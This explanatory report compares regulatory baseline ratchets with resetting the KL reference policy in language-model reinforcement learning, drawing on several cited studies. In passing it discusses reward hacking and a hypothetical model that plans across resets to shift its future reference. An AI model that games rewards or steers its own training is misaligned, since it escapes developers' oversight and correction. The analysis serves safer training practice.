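The agent then keeps about 21 per cent of a permanent improvement, whenever it makes the improvement, which is the same share as under a baseline that moves 20 per cent of the way to each new result. The two schemes give identical incentives in expectation, so random dates spread the ratchet evenly across years but don't reduce its average. Padding returns 0.79 for each unit lost, as under the moving baseline, so the agent loses by it.

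The date must stay secret, because an agent that knew this year would count could get back 3.96 units for each unit of padding. Padding is worthwhile once the agent believes there is more than about a 25 per cent chance that this year will count, so even a rumour that the company is preparing a reset could be enough to prompt it. The designer must not choose the date either, because they would be tempted to pick a year in which the agent had done well, and an agent that expected this would avoid having such a year.

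Random resets also make the baseline's accuracy unpredictable. There is an 11 per cent chance that the baseline will go ten years without an update. The designer could require a reset after ten years at the latest, but the agent would then know that the tenth year, if reached without a reset, was certain to count towards the new baseline.

Another version keeps the five-year schedule and draws one of the five years at random as the base year. On average this has the same effect on the baseline as counting all five years equally. But the baseline then contains one year's luck, with a variance of 24, whereas averaging the five years reduces the variance to 4.8. Averaging is therefore better unless the designer has to examine each base year in detail and can examine only one of the five.

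### Resetting from peers' results

The designer can avoid the ratchet by leaving the agent's results out of the reset. One method is to take the old baseline and add the change in the peers' average since the last reset. If the agent's baseline was 60 and its peers' average has risen from 65 to 69, the new baseline is 64. The agent keeps the full value of any improvement, and no year is a better time to improve than another.

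Adding the peers' change to the old baseline is safer than moving the baseline to the peers' level, because an agent that was always better or worse than its peers gets no windfall from the reset. In the earlier example, the low-cost ACO would not have received its unearned $250 per patient. But this method preserves every error in the first baseline, including any padding, and misses changes that affect only this agent. The peers must also be unable to gain from changing one another's baselines.

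Meyer and Vickers (1997) showed in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* that comparing an agent's results with its peers' can strengthen or weaken the ratchet, depending on whether the agents share temporary luck or lasting conditions.

Suppose a designer wants to estimate a help-desk agent's normal rate from one year's result. The designer's uncertainty about the rate has a variance of 25, and the agent's luck has a variance of 24. If the result is higher than expected, the designer should attribute part of the excess to a higher normal rate and raise the baseline by that amount.

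In the first case, all the agents also share a temporary shock with a variance of 16, such as a faulty product that the company soon withdraws. Without peers, the designer should attribute 25/(25 + 24 + 16), or 38 per cent, of any surprise to the normal rate. With enough peers to reveal the shock, the designer can subtract it, which makes the agent's result a clearer signal and raises the share to 25/(25 + 24), or 51 per cent. The comparison therefore strengthens the ratchet, because an extra solved case raises the next baseline by more.

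Now suppose there is no temporary shock, but the agents share a lasting change in difficulty, which accounts for 16 of the 25 units of uncertainty about the normal rate. Without peers, the share is again 51 per cent. With peers, the designer learns the lasting change from them, leaving only 9 units of uncertainty about this particular agent. The share falls to 9/(9 + 24), or 27 per cent, which weakens the ratchet.

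With a reset every five years and one base year, a unit of padding would return 1.7 without peer comparison and 2.2 with it in the first case. In the second case, peer comparison would reduce the return from 2.2 to 1.2. Agents would still gain by padding in all four situations. A designer who expects a certain amount of padding can add that amount back to the baseline, but each agent would still have a reason to pad, because the correction doesn't depend on what that agent did.

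## Resetting the reference policy during training

A frozen reference policy goes out of date, as a company's cost allowance does. After thousands of training steps, the frozen copy may be much worse at the task than the model being trained, yet the KL penalty still discourages every departure from it. Many developers therefore replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, which is called a reference reset.

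### Why training stalls

In the earlier two-answer example, the reference policy gives the better answer 10 per cent of the time, that answer is worth one point more than the other, and β is 0.5. For each unit of probability that training moves to the better answer, the objective rises by

1 − β × log(odds now / odds under the reference)

where the odds are the probability of the better answer divided by that of the worse one. At the start the two odds are equal, so the net gain is 1. When the model gives the better answer 30 per cent of the time, the net gain has fallen to 0.33, and at 45 per cent it is zero. Training then stops, although the better answer is still worth a full point more. If the developer makes the current model the new reference, the odds are equal again and the net gain returns to 1.

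Developers of reasoning models give similar reasons for resetting the reference. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on training its reasoning models, a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and updating the reference balances exploration against stability. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA (2025) observed that the KL penalty could come to dominate the loss, leaving only small policy updates. They wanted to keep the penalty because it also maintained variety in the model's answers.

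It is surprising that the penalty could dominate, because these developers use tiny values of β: 0.001 at DeepSeek and 0.0001 at NVIDIA. Part of the reason may be how they estimate the divergence. For each sampled answer, both papers compute

x − log x − 1, where x = π_ref(a) / π(a)

This estimate averages out to the KL divergence, but a single answer can distort it. If the reference is 100,000 times more likely than the policy to give an answer, that answer adds about 100,000 nats to the estimate. Even with β = 0.0001, this subtracts 10 points from the reward, when a correct solution might add only one. Such answers are rare, but they could cause spikes.

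### Ways to move the reference

The simplest method is to replace the reference after a fixed number of steps. DeepSeek did this every 400 steps when training R1-Zero and in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so it went through 25 resets before the end.

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) also reset the reference policy at fixed intervals, but mainly to keep the model from changing too fast. They reduced the reward for a correct answer as its reasoning got longer, and a model trained this way might learn to stop early and forget how to reason. A penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the model slows this but doesn't set a lower limit on length. If each round let the model shorten its reasoning by 10 per cent, ten rounds would leave about 35 per cent of the original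 length.

Another method is to reset the reference when progress stops. In *Scaling Up RL*, an NVIDIA team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in eight successive runs, and reset the reference when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. Each hard reset also cleared the optimizer's state, which is its record of recent gradients. Ackermann and colleagues trace the method to *ProRL*, an earlier paper by much of the same team.

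The first reset is the most informative, because the team kept the same training set-up afterwards. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply, but scores kept improving in the run after the reset. The reset also cleared the optimizer's state, which may have caused some of that improvement. In later runs the team also changed the data, the reward or the number of answers per question, so it is harder to tell what the resets contributed.

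A developer can also move the reference gradually. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update its weights after every training step:

new reference = (1 − α) × old reference + α × current model

This is the moving-baseline rule from the start of this report, with α in place of λ. At α = 0.6, one of their best settings, the original weights make up only 0.01 per cent of the reference after ten steps. They also tried replacing the reference outright, which worked well when done every 512 steps in some experiments and every 32 in others.

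They applied both methods to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a pair in which people preferred answer a to answer b, DPO tries to increase

margin = β × [log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) − log(π(b) / π_ref(b))]

Each pair influences the update in proportion to σ(−margin). That factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.02 once the margin reaches 4, so pairs the model has already learned hardly affect the update. A reset returns every margin to zero and every factor to 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that resetting also helps with a known fault of DPO, which often makes both answers in a pair less likely and shifts probability to answers that nobody has rated.

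### What a reset does to the constraint

As shown earlier, the best policy under the KL penalty is the reference with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. If the developer makes that policy the new reference and trains again until it converges, each answer gets the same factor a second time. After i rounds,

π_i(a) ∝ π_0(a) × exp(i × r(a) / β)

where π_0 is the original model. This is exactly the best policy for a single run with a penalty of β/i. In the two-answer example, the better answer starts with a weight of 0.1 and gains a factor of e² in each round:

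| Round | Probability of the better answer | Divergence from this round's reference | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.41 nats | 0.41 nats |
| 2 | 86% | 0.36 nats | 1.58 nats |
| 3 | 98% | 0.09 nats | 2.15 nats |

A developer who logged only the divergence from the current reference would think the model was settling down. Adding up the divergences from the three rounds wouldn't correct this, because they sum to only 0.86 nats, well under half the true total.

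The penalty limits how far the model diverges in each round, but not its total divergence from the original model. Here the total can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, because the original model gave the better answer one time in ten. It can go much higher when the better answer is rarer. For the earlier problem that the original reference solved once in 10,000 attempts, with β = 0.2, one reset raises the success rate from 1.5 to 69 per cent, and a second to 99.7 per cent.

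Resetting the reference policy is very useful if the answer being reinforced is correct. If the reward model mistakenly scores a wrong answer highly, the penalty would keep that answer rare in a single run, but after two resets the model would almost always give it.

Real training rounds may stop before they converge, and then the model moves less than the formula predicts. R1-Zero had 26 rounds with β = 0.001, counting the last stretch of training. If each had converged, together they would have been equivalent to a single run with β of about 0.00004. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards. The second reinforcement learning stage of R1 also used preference rewards from learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because DeepSeek had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

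### Do resets only loosen the penalty?

If resets only loosened the penalty, a smaller β would have the same effect. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on a task where models summarise Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model picked the better summary from each pair, and a second reward model was trained on those choices to supply the training reward. The gold model then evaluated the results to check whether the trained model had improved or had only exploited errors in the training reward.

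These are the percentages of cases in which the gold model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

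Resets helped three of the four models, and the smaller Pythia model with resets did better than the larger one with a fixed reference. Resets made practically no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Ackermann and colleagues then used the smaller Pythia model to compare resets with weaker penalties. They reset the reference every 200 steps with β = 0.3. By the formula, five such rounds should be equivalent to one run with β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the training reward was roughly the same as in a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06, but the gold model's score was significantly higher with resets. No fixed value of β they tried matched resets.

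They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to β/i in round i, which gave the same best policy in every round as resetting the reference. This did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets.

Resetting the reference and lowering the penalty gave different results in the experiments despite having the same theoretical optimum, which suggests that resets do more than loosen the constraint. The formula describes where training would end if it converged, but the two methods change the model differently along the way. At the start of round 2 in the two-answer example, the net gain from more of the better answer is 1 after a reset and 0.5 under the lowered penalty. A reset also ties the model to the policy the last round actually produced, whereas the lowered penalty still pulls it back towards the original.

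Ackermann and colleagues explain the difference by flat optima, where small changes to the model's parameters hardly change its reward. Right after each reset, the gradient jumped and the reward rose quickly. The gradient shrank only after the reward had levelled off. The model's sharpness, measured as the largest drop in reward from 32 small random changes to its parameters, then fell too. The reward model also made fewer errors on the model's answers, so the next round started where the reward was more reliable. If this is right, developers should keep training for a while after the reward stops rising. Longer rounds did give better results in the paper's tests, but Ackermann and colleagues settled on 200 steps because 400 took too much computing.

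These curves show that flatness and accuracy improved together, but not that one caused the other. The supporting theory also assumes that answers vary continuously, which isn't true of text. The success of gradient regularization, which penalises large gradients directly, is better evidence for this explanation.

#### Mixed results on other tasks

Resets did less well on AlpacaFarm, the set of general instructions that Ackermann and colleagues also used to test the fixed penalty. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained Qwen 2.5 model's answer to a reference answer:

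| Parameters | Fixed reference | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Resets and the fixed reference differ little except at the largest size, where resets did worse by 3.6 points. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the procedure twice more for the middle size, resets did worse by 2.8 points in one repeat and better by 3.9 in the other, so chance differences between runs are as large as most of those in the table. Training on this task was also short, at most 500 steps for the smallest and largest models, which is enough for only two resets if the interval was again 200.

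The evidence on DPO is also mixed. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, moving the reference raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate on a test of general instructions from 18.2 per cent to about 27.5 per cent. However, they took the 18.2 figure from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied, so differences between the experiments may explain some of the gap. When Ackermann and colleagues added resets to DPO on the summarisation task, the win rate changed by less than 2 points for all four models and fell for two of them. They suggest that DPO has less to gain because it has no reward model whose errors could create sharp peaks.

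Gorbatovski and colleagues agree that a lower β is not a substitute for moving the reference. They compared DPO models trained with fixed and moving references at the same divergence from the original model, and had GPT-4 score the answers. The two methods did about equally well close to the original, but quality declined further away with a fixed reference and held up better with a moving one.

### Could a model prepare for the next reset?

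A regulated company can gain by padding its costs before a scheduled reset of its baseline. Ordinary policy-gradient training gives a language model no such incentive, because it doesn't reward an answer for making the next reference policy more favourable.

That changes if the objective covers several rounds. Suppose the model in the two-answer example maximised its total reward minus penalties over two rounds, with a reset in between. The best policy in round 1 would then give the better answer 72 per cent of the time instead of 45. This lowers the round 1 total by 0.07 points because the penalty is larger, but raises the round 2 total by 0.18 because the new reference gives the better answer more often.

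The company holds back before a reset, whereas this model would rush ahead, because the company's baseline is subtracted from its result, while the reference policy only penalises some answers more than others. If the developer instead subtracted the reference model's score from the reward and reset that model between rounds, the usual ratchet effect would return.

An engineer could accidentally create an objective that spans resets by crediting each answer with rewards that come after later resets, as in the earlier example of the running average. A model that understood its training schedule and cared about its later behaviour could also plan across resets without being rewarded for it. Developers already make some choices that span resets. Ayoub and colleagues, for example, chose the reset interval that gave the most accurate model. Trying a handful of intervals is unlikely to produce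 a model that plans around resets, but automatically selecting among thousands of training runs by their final scores would be riskier.

### How to reset more safely

The main risk is therefore that a series of small, approved changes adds up to a large one that nobody has checked. A developer can guard against this as follows:

1. Keep the original model, and decide before training how far the policy may move from it without a full review.
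2. Before each reset, have the current model answer a fixed set of perhaps 1,000 questions. For each answer, calculate log(π(a) / π_0(a)) for the whole text, and average the results to estimate the total divergence.
3. Have people, exact checks or a different judge score the same answers. The model that supplies the training reward can't do this, because it would repeat its own mistakes.
4. Reset only if these scores have held up. If they have fallen, go back to the last good checkpoint first, because otherwise the damaged model becomes the new reference.
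5. If the total divergence reaches the limit, collect new human preferences on the current model's answers and retrain the reward model before continuing.

This takes little extra computing, because the original model only has to process the test answers. The questions should also be separate from those used to report final results. In *Scaling Up RL*, the team decided when to reset partly by looking at validation scores, some of which came from the same benchmarks it used to evaluate the finished model. This may have made the model's results look slightly better than they were.

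For a firmer limit, the developer can add a second, weaker penalty of strength β₀ towards the original model and never reset that penalty. Once the model stops changing from round to round, it equals its latest reference, so the resettable penalty has no effect and only the fixed one balances the reward. The model therefore approaches the best policy for a single run with β₀, however many resets there are. In the two-answer example, a fixed penalty of 0.2 would hold the probability of the better answer at 94 per cent and the total divergence at 1.96 nats. The developer would have to run both reference models on every training answer.
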